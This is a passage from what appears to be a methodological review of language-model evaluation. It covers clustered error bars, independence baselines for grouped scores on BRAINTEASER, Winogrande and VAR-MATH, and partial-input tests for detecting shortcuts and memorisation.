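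Instance-level accuracy over all items needs more care. Three versions of one puzzle tell us less about a model than three separate puzzles if the model tends to get them right or wrong together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error. For $N$ items in total, with $c_{gi}$ equal to 1 if the model gets item $i$ of group $g$ right and 0 if not, it is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\Bigl(SE^2+\frac1{N^2}\sum_g\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(c_{gi}-\bar a)(c_{gj}-\bar a)\Bigr)^{1/2},$$

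where $SE$ is the ordinary standard error. The sum is positive if items in the same group tend to have the same result. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the ordinary standard error is 0.86 points and the clustered one is 1.62. On the reading benchmark DROP, the clustered error is about three times the ordinary one.

For groups of equal size $k$, the correction multiplies the variance by $1+\rho(k-1)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between items in a group. *GYROval* (2026), which measures cultural values in language models, uses this formula to argue against treating repeated measurements as independent. The MGSM figures imply a correlation of about 0.28. The correlation can be negative when the cue is unchanged. It is −0.25 for the model that reasons on 60% of pairs, so the variance of its instance-level accuracy is a quarter smaller than it would be if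 the items were independent.

Another option is to fit a statistical model with one random term for each group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that this gives the same correction when all items in a group are equally correlated. The model suits groups that differ in difficulty, but a shared random term can only add positive correlation between items in a group, so it can't represent the negative correlation that an unchanged cue produces.

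All these formulas become unreliable when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals for 100 independent questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and intervals based on clustered errors were also too narrow in small samples. *GYROval* mentions about 50 clusters as a common minimum. For a single proportion such as a group score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which both remain sensible near 0% and 100%.

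#### Repeated answers

Reasoning models usually generate text with some randomness, so their results on the same questions can vary between runs. Yao and colleagues collect several answers to each VAR-MATH variant. In each round of their bootstrap, they draw one stored answer per variant at random and calculate the loose and strict scores. They report the mean and standard deviation of each score over many rounds.

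Because the draws are independent, the average strict score for one problem approaches the product of each variant's share of correct answers. If a model answers each of five variants correctly 80% of the time, its strict score on that problem averages 32.8%. If it always solves four variants and never the fifth, its loose score is still 80% but its strict score is zero. A low strict score can therefore come from unreliable answers even when the model can solve every variant.

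The standard deviation from this bootstrap measures only how much the score varies between runs on the same problems, not how the model would do on other problems. For example, Qwen2.5-MATH-7B has a strict score of 0.0 on the AIME 2025 problems, with a standard deviation of 0.0. If we treat the 30 problems as a sample and count each as one failure, the 95% Wilson interval is 0 to 11.4%.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these sources data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, which comes from the random choice of answers. Asking each question $K$ times divides only the prediction variance by $K$. In Miller's example, the chance of solving a question is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Four answers per question then halve the total variance compared with one, and more answers can remove at most two thirds of it.

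Making the model always give its most probable answer removes the randomness, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce error. In a similar example with true-or-false questions, it turns every partial chance of success into a certain success or failure, which triples the variance between questions. Studies that ask each variant only once have a related problem. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how much a model's results depend on changes to the prompt, splits the variance into one part between questions and another between versions of the same question. Any randomness in the answers counts towards the second part, so that part is an upper limit on the effect of the changes.

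#### More templates or more versions

Enevoldsen and colleagues had 100 templates with 20 versions each, and calculated whether it would help more to add templates or versions. If $q$ is the model's chance of solving a version of a given template and $n$ is the number of versions, the variance between the templates' measured accuracies is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{template}}+\frac{\mathbb E[q(1-q)]}{n}.$$

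With 20 versions, the first term makes up 93% of the total. Going from 10 versions to 20 reduced the standard error by only 3%, and adding more could reduce it by at most another 3.4%. A model's accuracy in one language had a standard error of 2.29 points, and halving that would take about 400 templates. Enevoldsen and colleagues note that their versions differ mainly in names, numbers and surface details. Versions with different structures would vary more, so adding them would help more.

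These figures are for average accuracy. With an all-or-nothing score, adding versions to a group also changes what the score measures, because a group of 20 is harder to get entirely right than a group of five, so the group size has to stay fixed as the number of templates grows.

#### Testing the difference from the baseline

The independence baseline is an estimate calculated from the same answers as the group score. Miller considers resampling unnecessary for simple averages, but the difference between a group score and a product of accuracies is more complicated. A practical method is to draw whole groups at random with replacement, recalculate both figures, and repeat this many times. Drawing single items would break up the groups and lose the pattern of failures within them. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, also resamples whole groups when it calculates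 intervals.

Resampling doesn't make up for a small benchmark, and Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow in small samples. At 80% accuracy on 30 pairs, randomly arranging the errors is enough to give group scores a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. The four-point shortfall of a model that follows a cue on 40% of pairs would be hard to distinguish from that random variation. The benchmark would need about 64 pairs for the shortfall to reach two standard deviations.

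## What grouped scores have shown about fine-tuned models

Most published gaps between instance-level and group-level accuracy look ordinary compared with the baselines, although several papers take them as evidence of shortcuts or memorisation. The models generally solve at least as many groups as they would if their errors were unrelated, and prompted models often have gaps as large as those of fine-tuned ones. Better evidence of either shortcuts or memorisation comes from a few cases in which extra training raised a model's score on the original questions but not on the variants.

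### Winograd sentences scored in pairs

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues also scored their RoBERTa-large model on 284 pairs from the development set of Winogrande, the dataset they had used for fine-tuning. The table compares these results with those for the 136 Winograd Schema Challenge pairs. Its last three columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Test | Single sentences | Pairs | Independence baseline | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
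|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 89.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 20.6% | 0% |
| Winogrande | 71.5% | 58.5% | 51.1% | 26.1% | 15.5% |

The gap between sentence accuracy and pair accuracy is larger on Winogrande (13.0 points) than on the Winograd Schema Challenge (10.3 points). But the model's pair accuracy on Winogrande was 7 points higher than it would be if its errors were unrelated, while on the Winograd Schema Challenge it was a point lower. In all 28 Winograd Schema Challenge pairs that the model failed, it got exactly one sentence right. A cue that ignores the changed word would produce this pattern, but chance could too, because a model with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would get both sentences wrong in only one or two of the 136 pairs.

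The two sentences in a Winogrande pair have opposite answers. When the model got both wrong, it must therefore have answered the two sentences differently, so it was not ignoring the edit that distinguishes them.

These results also depend on which items are counted in the instance-level score. The model scored 78.3% on the whole Winogrande development set, which includes sentences without a partner. With that score, the gap would be 20 points instead of 13. Elazar and colleagues suspect that the unpaired sentences are easier and may contain cues.

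### Puzzles that the models had not trained on

Jiang and colleagues tested BRAINTEASER in 2023 on models that had not trained on its puzzles and saw no worked examples. These are some of their results, with the independence baseline added:

| Who answered | Puzzles | Original | Reworded | New scene | Group | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Sentence | 90.7% | 90.7% | 94.4% | 88.9% | 77.8% |
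| ChatGPT | Sentence | 60.8% | 59.3% | 67.9% | 39.7% | 24.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | Sentence | 43.5% | 40.2% | 46.4% | 20.1% | 8.1% |
| People | Word | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 89.6% | 77.0% |
| ChatGPT | Word | 56.1% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 29.3% | 15.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | Word | 19.5% | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 0.9% |

Jiang and colleagues infer that the models are far from reasoning consistently, because every model's score falls a lot when it has to solve the whole group, whereas people's scores hardly fall. But people made few mistakes, so their scores could fall only a little. On sentence puzzles, ChatGPT's group score was 15 points higher than it would be if its errors were unrelated, and people's was 11 points higher. The human scores also come from only 102 questions, in 34 groups, which three annotators answered.

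Jiang and colleagues report another sign of inconsistency: among the puzzles whose new scene ChatGPT solved, it missed the original or the rewording 45% of the time. If its errors were unrelated, the rate would be higher, at 64% for sentence puzzles and 71% for word puzzles.

ChatGPT was more likely to solve a puzzle moved to a new scene if it had solved both the original and the rewording. For sentence puzzles, it solved the new scene 78% of the time when it had got both right, compared with 57% otherwise. For word puzzles, the figures were 67% and 40%. A model that had only memorised riddles from websites would not show this difference. But some puzzles may be easier than others in every version, so the difference doesn't prove that ChatGPT understood the tricks.

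Individual errors are also hard to interpret. In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river without getting wet because the river is frozen. ChatGPT and an 11-billion-parameter FlanT5 answered the original and the reworded version correctly. In the version with a new scene, a man who can't swim has to cross, and both models chose an option in which he jumps half a mile. Jiang and colleagues classify this as memorisation. But "The river was frozen" was the correct answer in the new scene too, so a model that had memorised only that phrase could have chosen it again, and any memorised link must also have involved the story.

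### Fine-tuned and prompted systems on the same puzzles

The 2024 SemEval competition allowed a direct comparison of fine-tuned and prompted systems, but the test was very small. It had 40 groups of sentence puzzles and 32 groups of word puzzles, so one group is worth 2.5 or 3.1 points. (The organisers' data table lists 120 word items, which would make 40 groups. But 492 items minus 396 for training leaves 96, the number that Panagiotopoulos, Filandrianos and colleagues (2024) give in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 9*, and the leaderboard scores are multiples of 1/32.)

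The table shows a selection of systems. The GPT-4 rows come from the organisers, and the other names are those of the teams.

| System | Method | Puzzles | Original | Reworded | New scene | Group | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelhak | Fine-tuned | Sentence | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| ALF | Fine-tuned | Sentence | 92.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 72.5% |
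| YNU-HPCC | Fine-tuned | Sentence | 90.0% | 82.5% | 80.0% | 72.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4 | Prompted | Sentence | 92.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 63.0% |
| BITS Pilani | Prompted | Sentence | 97.5% | 92.5% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 72.2% |
| Mothman | Prompted | Sentence | 97.5% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 66.3% |
| Abdelhak | Fine-tuned | Word | 62.5% | 62.5% | 59.4% | 40.6% | 23.2% |
| AmazUtah_NLP | Fine-tuned | Word | 84.4% | 81.2% | 75.0% | 59.4% | 51.4% |
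| GPT-4 | Prompted | Word | 87.5% | 87.5% | 81.3% | 62.5% | 62.2% |
| GeminiPro | Prompted | Word | 78.1% | 71.9% | 84.4% | 59.4% | 47.4% |

All ten group scores are at or above the baseline. Both prompted and fine-tuned systems have gaps between instance and group accuracy, and on sentence puzzles the prompted systems' gaps are mostly larger, though the organisers took the gap in the fine-tuned systems as evidence of shortcut learning. ALF, which fine-tuned its model, and BITS Pilani, which prompted GPT-4, each answered 108 of the 120 sentence items correctly, but ALF solved 33 groups and BITS Pilani solved 31. In their own comparison, Jiang and colleagues found that adding the rewordings generally lowered the scores of fine-tuned systems less than those of prompted ones.

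ALF's whole 10-point gap comes from its lower score on new scenes. Its group score equals its score on new scenes, so it solved the other two versions of every puzzle whose new scene it solved. The gap is four puzzles, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4 to 23 points.

The new scenes may be harder for models, or the models may have an advantage on the originals, which come from public websites. GPT-4 was not fine-tuned on BRAINTEASER but had exactly the same scores as ALF on the originals and the new scenes, so fine-tuning isn't needed to explain the drop. On the full benchmark, GPT-4 fell from 94.2% on original sentence puzzles to 85.2% on new scenes, and from 81.1% to 64.0% on word puzzles. People did no worse on the new scenes of either type, so GPT-4's drop more likely comes from original riddles in its pretraining data, or from wording that is difficult only for models, than from puzzles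 that are harder for everyone.

The best sentence-puzzle system has almost no gap between instance-level and group-level accuracy. Kelious and Okirim (2024), in *Abdelhak at SemEval-2024 Task 9*, fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a small model similar to BERT, for five passes through the training data. Their model scores each option separately alongside the question and picks the highest. It failed only two groups, both because of the version set in a new scene. The result is impressive, but a cue in the options could also help with all three versions of a puzzle. The organisers expected most of the tricks in the test to appear in the training puzzles too, which would particularly help fine-tuned models.

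The same approach scored only 61.5% on word puzzles, whose answers often depend on spelling. Kelious and Okirim compare their system with ChatGPT, which scored 59% on sentence puzzles and 27% on word puzzles. The word-puzzle score is close to guessing and about half of what Jiang and colleagues measured on the full benchmark. Jiang and colleagues had told ChatGPT that the question was a brain teaser requiring creative thinking, while Kelious and Okirim gave it only the question and the options and asked for a number. Prompting can therefore affect scores as much as the differences in method that the competition was meant to reveal.

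Fine-tuning results vary just as much. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues also fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base on the puzzles. Their version scored 71.7% on sentence puzzles, compared with 98.3% for Kelious and Okirim's, but it did better on word puzzles, scoring 68.7% compared with 61.5%. Farokh and Zeinali (2024), in *ALF at SemEval-2024 Task 9*, report 93.3% for their best model, although the leaderboard lists the ALF entry at 90.0%. In *RiddleMasters at SemEval-2024 Task 9*, Take and Tran (2024) found that a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model nearly matched GPT-4.

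The leaderboard also favours lucky results, because it kept each team's best of up to three submissions and ranked 48 teams on sentence puzzles. The organisers acknowledge that, with so many systems, some were likely to do very well on 120 items by chance.

### Training that helped only with the originals

The independence baseline can't detect a cue that favours the original questions. To find one, we can compare a model with and without some extra training and see which versions of the puzzles improve.

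Jiang and colleagues tested CAR, a model further trained on questions and answers generated from databases of commonsense facts. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of DeBERTa-v3-base on BRAINTEASER, one of which had already been trained on more than 600 other language tasks. The table shows word-puzzle scores with and without the additional training, with RoBERTa-large, the reference Jiang and colleagues used for CAR, in the first row.

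| Model | Groups tested | Original | Reworded | New scene | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 164 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% |
| CAR | 164 | 38.4% | 31.1% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on BRAINTEASER | 32 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| DeBERTa, 600 tasks first, then BRAINTEASER | 32 | 81.2% | 78.1% | 40.6% | 28.1% |

CAR scored almost twice as high as RoBERTa-large on the original riddles but no higher on the new scenes, and both models solved 10 groups. People found the new scenes no harder, and most of the other models in the study did better on them than on the originals, so greater difficulty doesn't explain this. Memorised riddles are also an unlikely explanation, because CAR's training questions came from a database of facts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra training taught associations between words, such as synonyms. Those associations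 would work as a cue if they happened to favour the right answer in the original riddles but not in the new scenes, though nobody can identify the cue from these scores.

In the DeBERTa comparison, training on the extra tasks raised the score on originals by two puzzles and lowered the score on new scenes by five. The model trained on the extra tasks solved both the original and the rewording for 23 puzzles, and it solved the new scene for 9 of those (39%). It also solved the new scene for 4 of the other 9 puzzles (44%), so solving the familiar versions gave it no advantage on the new one. The model trained without the extra tasks solved the new scene for 14 of the 21 puzzles whose other versions it had solved (67%), and for 4 of the remaining 11 (36%).

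We would expect that if the extra tasks had included similar riddles, and Panagiotopoulos and colleagues do mention a riddle dataset among the sources for such collections. The 40.6-point drop from originals to new scenes is too large to be due to chance if we consider this model alone. But Panagiotopoulos and colleagues tested many models, and this one stands out partly because we chose the most extreme case.

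The usual comparison would not have indicated a problem in either case. CAR's group score is above its independence baseline of 2.4%, and the second DeBERTa model's is slightly above its baseline of 26%.

Results on sentence puzzles are more encouraging. After fine-tuning on BRAINTEASER, RoBERTa-large scored 70.0% on original sentence puzzles, 72.5% on new scenes and 55.0% on groups. Without fine-tuning, it scored 43.5%, 46.4% and 20.1% on the full benchmark. The test sets differ, but accuracy seems to have improved as much on new scenes as on the originals.

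The group scores need checking before anyone relies on them. For a variant of the task in which the model judges each option separately, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues report that a DeBERTa model scored 55% on new scenes and 65% on whole groups. This combination is impossible, so at least one figure is wrong.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Almost every BRAINTEASER item contains a trick, so the benchmark can't be used to detect whether a model has learned to expect one. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tests for this by comparing how models do on riddles and on versions with no trick. It uses more recent models than those in the SemEval competition.

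| Model | Riddles | Versions without a trick |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% |

*The Riddle Riddle* does not report a group score, but if each riddle has one plain counterpart, the item scores limit it to a narrow range. Claude Opus 4.6 would solve both versions in 29% to 30% of pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 89% to 91%. All the models except Gemini 3.1 Pro often still looked for an inventive answer when the question had a plain one. On a benchmark where every version has a trick, that habit would raise the group score instead of lowering it.

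*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) examines the effect of familiar wording. It compares well-known puzzles with altered versions that look similar, then moves the altered versions into a new story. On the 64 puzzles used for this comparison, every model did better with the new story than with the familiar one. Both versions of each altered puzzle required the same reasoning, so the models probably struggled with the familiar one because it resembled a puzzle they had memorised. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 did better on the altered puzzles than the other models did.

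These models were all trained extensively after pretraining, but neither comparison includes the same model before that training, so we can't tell whether the habit came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

### Competition problems with new numbers

VAR-MATH does include models from before and after fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues tested open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, most of which had trained with reinforcement learning (RL). These are the scores on AMC 2023, where "loose" is the average over all versions of a problem and "strict" requires every version to be right:

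| Model | Training | Original | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | Base | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | RL | 58.3% | 49.9% | 28.9% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | RL | 61.4% | 52.2% | 33.6% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | RL | 65.6% | 54.4% | 36.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | RL | 73.9% | 72.0% | 57.0% |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | RL | 78.6% | 75.8% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Base | 33.4% | 27.4% | 3.1% |
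| SRPO-Qwen-32B | RL | 86.7% | 73.9% | 51.5% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.8% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that some RL methods teach superficial heuristics that fail when the numbers change. Light-R1-7B-DS, for example, scored 23.7 points lower on the strict score, which requires it to get every version of a problem right, than on the original problems. But only 2.8 of those points come from changing the numbers. The other 20.9 are the difference between its average score over the versions and its strict score.

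Light-R1's strict score is also far above the independence baseline of 25%, which is how often five independent answers would all be right if each had a 75.8% chance. If the problems differ in difficulty according to a beta distribution with $d=1$, the expected score is 54.8%, almost exactly Light-R1's. Ordinary differences in difficulty are therefore enough to produce the second part of the gap, though this doesn't rule out a shortcut.

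The base models' results are a more serious problem for the claim about RL. Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, which had no RL training, has the largest relative drop on AMC 2023, from 36.9% to 2.0%. It also lost 14.2 points when the numbers changed, more than any of the RL-trained models. This would fit the evidence that Qwen's pretraining data contained benchmark problems.

Yao and colleagues report average drops of 47.9% on AMC 2023, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025 for RL-trained models. These figures match the averages across all six 7-billion-parameter models in their results, including the base model. Without the base model, the average drops would be 38.5%, 56.6% and 67.4%.

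Relative drops also make weak models look worse. A model that gets few versions right will almost never solve five in a row, whatever the reason for its errors. The RL-trained SRPO-Qwen-32B fell slightly further in absolute terms than Qwen2.5-MATH-7B (35.2 points compared with 34.9).

Compared with Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, all five RL-trained models of the same size gained more on the loose score than on the original AMC problems. They gained between 27 and 53 points on the loose score and between 21 and 42 on the original problems. If RL had mainly taught them the answers to the original problems, we would expect larger gains there than on the loose score. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in more than their use of RL.

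Some fine-tuned models were exceptions and gained more on the original problems than on the loose score. On AMC, SRPO-Qwen-32B gained 53 points over its base model on the original problems and 47 on the loose score. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero-7B gained 23 points on the originals and 14 on the loose score. It may have learned something specific to the original problems, but the nine-point difference amounts to fewer than three of the 30 problems and does not recur on AIME 2025.

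#### The strongest models in the test

Yao and colleagues also tested four much stronger models from 2025. All four solved every original AMC problem, and their strict scores there ranged from 93.4% to 98.8%. The AIME problems were harder for them:

| Model | Competition | Original | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME 2024 | 86.8% | 82.3% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | AIME 2024 | 84.1% | 80.1% | 69.5% |
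| SEED-THINK-v1.6 | AIME 2024 | 87.5% | 82.7% | 73.4% |
| OpenAI-o4-mini-high | AIME 2024 | 91.8% | 89.0% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME 2025 | 81.5% | 75.2% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 75.7% | 61.6% |
| SEED-THINK-v1.6 | AIME 2025 | 81.7% | 75.3% | 58.8% |
| OpenAI-o4-mini-high | AIME 2025 | 93.4% | 87.0% | 76.7% |

Changing the numbers in the AIME 2025 problems lowered each model's score by 6.3 to 6.9 points. Models from four developers would be unlikely to lose nearly the same amount if the drop came from what each had memorised. Something in the questions, such as harder numbers or faulty answer keys, would be a simpler explanation. The models also lost less on the AIME 2024 problems. Leaked answers would tend to cause a larger drop on these older problems, which had more time to enter training data.

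The strict scores are lower again, partly because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. To separate this inconsistency from the effect of changing the numbers, we would need to know how often a model solves the unchanged problem five times in a row, which Yao and colleagues do not report.

### Repeated attempts at the same problem

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, ran a control of this kind. For each of 100 problems from AMC 2023, AIME 2025 and AIME 2026, they wrote three paraphrases and three versions with new numbers and a new answer. The models made 16 attempts at each variant and 48 at each original.

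One study compared three versions of each of three small models: the base model, the version its developer released, and a version the researchers trained with SFT on worked solutions, mostly from a stronger model. The released Qwen3 models had been trained first to imitate larger models' solutions, then to match the larger models' predictions on text the small models wrote themselves. The released DeepSeek-Math model had been trained with RL.

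| Model | Stage | One attempt, original | At least one success in 48, original | At least one paraphrase solved | All three paraphrases solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 10.5% | 49% | 53% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | SFT | 38.7% | 76% | 75% | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B | Released | 68.4% | 90% | 89% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 12.8% | 50% | 55% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 46.5% | 82% | 81% | 65% |
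| Qwen3-8B | Released | 69.6% | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Base | 1.1% | 22% | 22% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | SFT | 7.4% | 48% | 46% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Released (RL) | 9.7% | 41% | 45% | 20% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the training of the released Qwen3 models made their solutions robust to rewording, while the RL training of DeepSeek-Math did not. However, they count a paraphrase as solved if at least one of the 16 attempts is right, so the last column depends heavily on how often a model succeeds on a single attempt.

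Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, whichever paraphrase it sees. In 16 attempts, it will solve a given paraphrase at least once with probability $1-0.95^{16}$, or 56%, and all three with probability $0.56^3$, or about 18%. If its chance per attempt rises to 20%, its probability of solving all three rises to 92%, even though rewording makes no difference to the model at either stage.

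The control suggests that something similar happened in the experiment. Li and colleagues divided the 48 attempts at each original problem into three batches of 16 and treated each batch as a paraphrase. The share of problems solved in all three batches rose from the base model to SFT, and again to the released Qwen3 models, just as it had for real paraphrases. The RL-trained DeepSeek-Math model scored within 4 points of the SFT version on the originals, the paraphrases and the problems with new numbers.

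The middle columns of the table also show little sign that rewording made the problems harder for these models, before or after fine-tuning. With 48 attempts in total, the models solved about as many problems when the attempts were spread over three paraphrases as when they all used the original wording. The largest difference was 5 points, in favor of the paraphrases.

The DeepSeek-Math comparison, with scores of 21% and 20%, also doesn't show what RL adds to SFT, because DeepSeek applied RL to its own SFT model, not to the one Li and colleagues trained.

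A stricter test excludes the original wording and pools the paraphrases with the problems that have new numbers. The Qwen3-4B base model solved 37% of the AIME problems at least once in 96 such attempts, compared with 72% after SFT and 88% for the released version. Half of these problems come from the 2026 competition, held after Qwen3's release. Fine-tuning evidently improved more than recall of the original questions, although one success in 96 attempts is a very lenient standard.

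Li and colleagues also tried to detect memorisation directly. They trained each base model on 200 problems for up to 20 passes and tested whether its probabilities for the correct answers could distinguish those problems from 200 unseen ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no result was above 0.65. DeepSeek-Math already reached 0.65 before this training, so part of that score came from differences between the two sets of problems. A negative result from a method that can barely detect 20 passes over the same problems is weak evidence that a fine-tuned model has not memorised its training data.

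## Testing whether a shortcut causes the gap

The most direct way to show that a model uses a shortcut is to change the suspected cue, leave everything else alone, and see whether the model's answers follow it. Hiding part of the question is easier, but that mainly shows whether the dataset contains a cue, and a model trained on complete questions may not rely on it. Several other faults can also produce a gap between instance-level and group-level accuracy, and each has its own check:

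| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Ask the same question several times | The answers vary as much between repeats as between variants |
| Harder or faulty variants | Give both versions to people, and recheck the answer key | People also do worse on the variants, or the key is wrong |
| Missing knowledge | Ask for the necessary fact separately, then supply it in the prompt | The model doesn't know the fact, and its errors disappear when it has it |
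| Sensitivity to format | Reorder the options, relabel them or reword the instructions | Answers change although the question is the same |
| Memorised test items | Write new questions of the same type, or look for the test items in the training data | The model does well only on questions it could have seen |
| Shortcut | Add, remove or reverse the cue without changing anything else that matters | Answers follow the cue, including on new questions |

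Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a model might have memorised some of the originals and use a shortcut on the rest, so evidence for one explanation doesn't rule out the others.

### Hiding part of the question

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure. The investigator keeps only a chosen part of the input in every training and test item, then trains and tests a new model on those reduced items. If the new model scores well above chance, the remaining part contains information about the answer. Niven and Kao did this when they trained BERT on warrants alone.

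In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco et al. (2021) ran this test on four benchmarks: the mirrored version of Niven and Kao's argument task, ARC (school science questions), PIQA (choosing between two ways to achieve a practical goal) and CommonsenseQA. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and a version of COMET, which had extra training on commonsense facts.

| Benchmark | Part kept | Chance | RoBERTa, full input | RoBERTa, part | COMET, full input | COMET, part |
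|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Claim and warrants | 50% | 83.1% | 78.5% | 79.5% | 78.2% |
| Arguments | Reason and warrants | 50% | 83.1% | 50.0% | 79.5% | 50.0% |
| PIQA | Solutions | 50% | 79.5% | 73.5% | 79.4% | 72.4% |
| ARC | Answer options | 25% | 43.5% | 24.5% | 42.2% | 34.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer options | 20% | 73.8% | 21.8% | 72.7% | 18.4% |

The PIQA result is suspicious because RoBERTa lost only 6 points when it had to choose a solution without being given the goal. The drop might be small because one solution is bad advice whatever the goal is. Branco and colleagues reject this explanation, but ruling it out would require testing people on the solutions alone.

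The argument result is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. Someone who knows only the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly can guess that the warrant "other search engines do not redirect to Google" fits the claim better than the opposite warrant does. A model could make the same guess without using any accidental cue.

Branco and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised test items, by searching the pretraining data for word sequences from the tests. They found matches for 13.2% of PIQA items and none for the argument task. Leaving out the matching PIQA items lowered RoBERTa's score by only 0.6 points, so memorisation of exact text probably doesn't explain the score. They then looked for individual words that predicted the answers but found none predictive enough to account for the scores. The partial-input results therefore suggest that the models use a cue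 that nobody has identified.

In another test, they used a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until the model gives a wrong answer. This reduced RoBERTa's accuracy by 61.5% on PIQA and 27.4% on CommonsenseQA, relative to its original accuracy on each. In one ARC question, changing "ability" to "capacity" in a wrong option made RoBERTa choose it. These models were sensitive to wording, but the program tries many replacements and keeps whichever works, so its success doesn't identify a particular cue.

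### Limits of partial-input tests

When a model succeeds on partial input, a model trained on full input could ignore the rest, but it may not. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models do this on SNLI, another natural language inference dataset. RoBERTa scored 70% when given only the second sentence of each pair (the hypothesis) and 91% when given both.

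They then took pairs that a simple model could solve and rewrote the first sentence, called the premise, so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. She is in a lush green field in the original premise and on an ox in the Sahara in the edited one. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong.

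RoBERTa averaged 73% on 300 edited SNLI pairs, so it usually used the premise. But its accuracy depended heavily on the type of edit: it got 90% right when the edit turned a contradiction into an implication, and only 42% when it turned a neutral pair into one. The average is also well below its 91% on ordinary pairs, which may be because the model still followed the cue some of the time, because some of the edited pairs were harder, or both.

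Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that running the full-input model with the premise deleted, rather than edited, is unreliable. The model never saw incomplete pairs in training, so an odd answer may just be a reaction to unfamiliar input. They instead replace the premise with one from another item, which almost always makes the two sentences unrelated. They keep the pairs that the model had not already called unrelated, make five replacements for each, and count how often the model's answer changes.

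Elazar and colleagues found that reliance on partial input depended mostly on the dataset. As they added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, its test accuracy rose but it became less responsive to the replacements. However, the replacement test misses shortcuts that use both sentences. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that uses the word-overlap shortcut would also change its answer and pass.

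The opposite mistake is to treat a dataset as clean because a partial-input model fails on it. Feng and colleagues showed why this is a mistake by adding one code word to each sentence of an inference pair. When the premise contains code word A, B in the hypothesis means "implies", F means "contradicts" and D means "neutral". When the premise contains C, B means "contradicts". Neither code word predicts the label by itself, so a model that sees only one sentence can't use the shortcut. But the two code words together determine the label, so a model that sees the whole pair can get every label right without understanding either sentence.

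They also found a weaker pattern of this kind in SNLI itself. BERT scored 70.1% on hypotheses alone and 74.6% with the last noun of the premise added. With that noun, it solved 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only model had missed. For example, "camera" helped it classify "The young boy is crying" as contradicting the premise, probably because children near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling.

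The mirrored argument task is similar. A model can get 78.5% of the items right from the claim and warrants, but only half without the claim. A test on the reason and warrants alone would therefore have suggested that the dataset was clean.

### Reasoning models that see only the options

Recent tests usually give an existing model only the answer options and tell it to choose one. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) did this with 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Step-by-step reasoning significantly improved options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. It did so in more combinations when the models also saw the questions.

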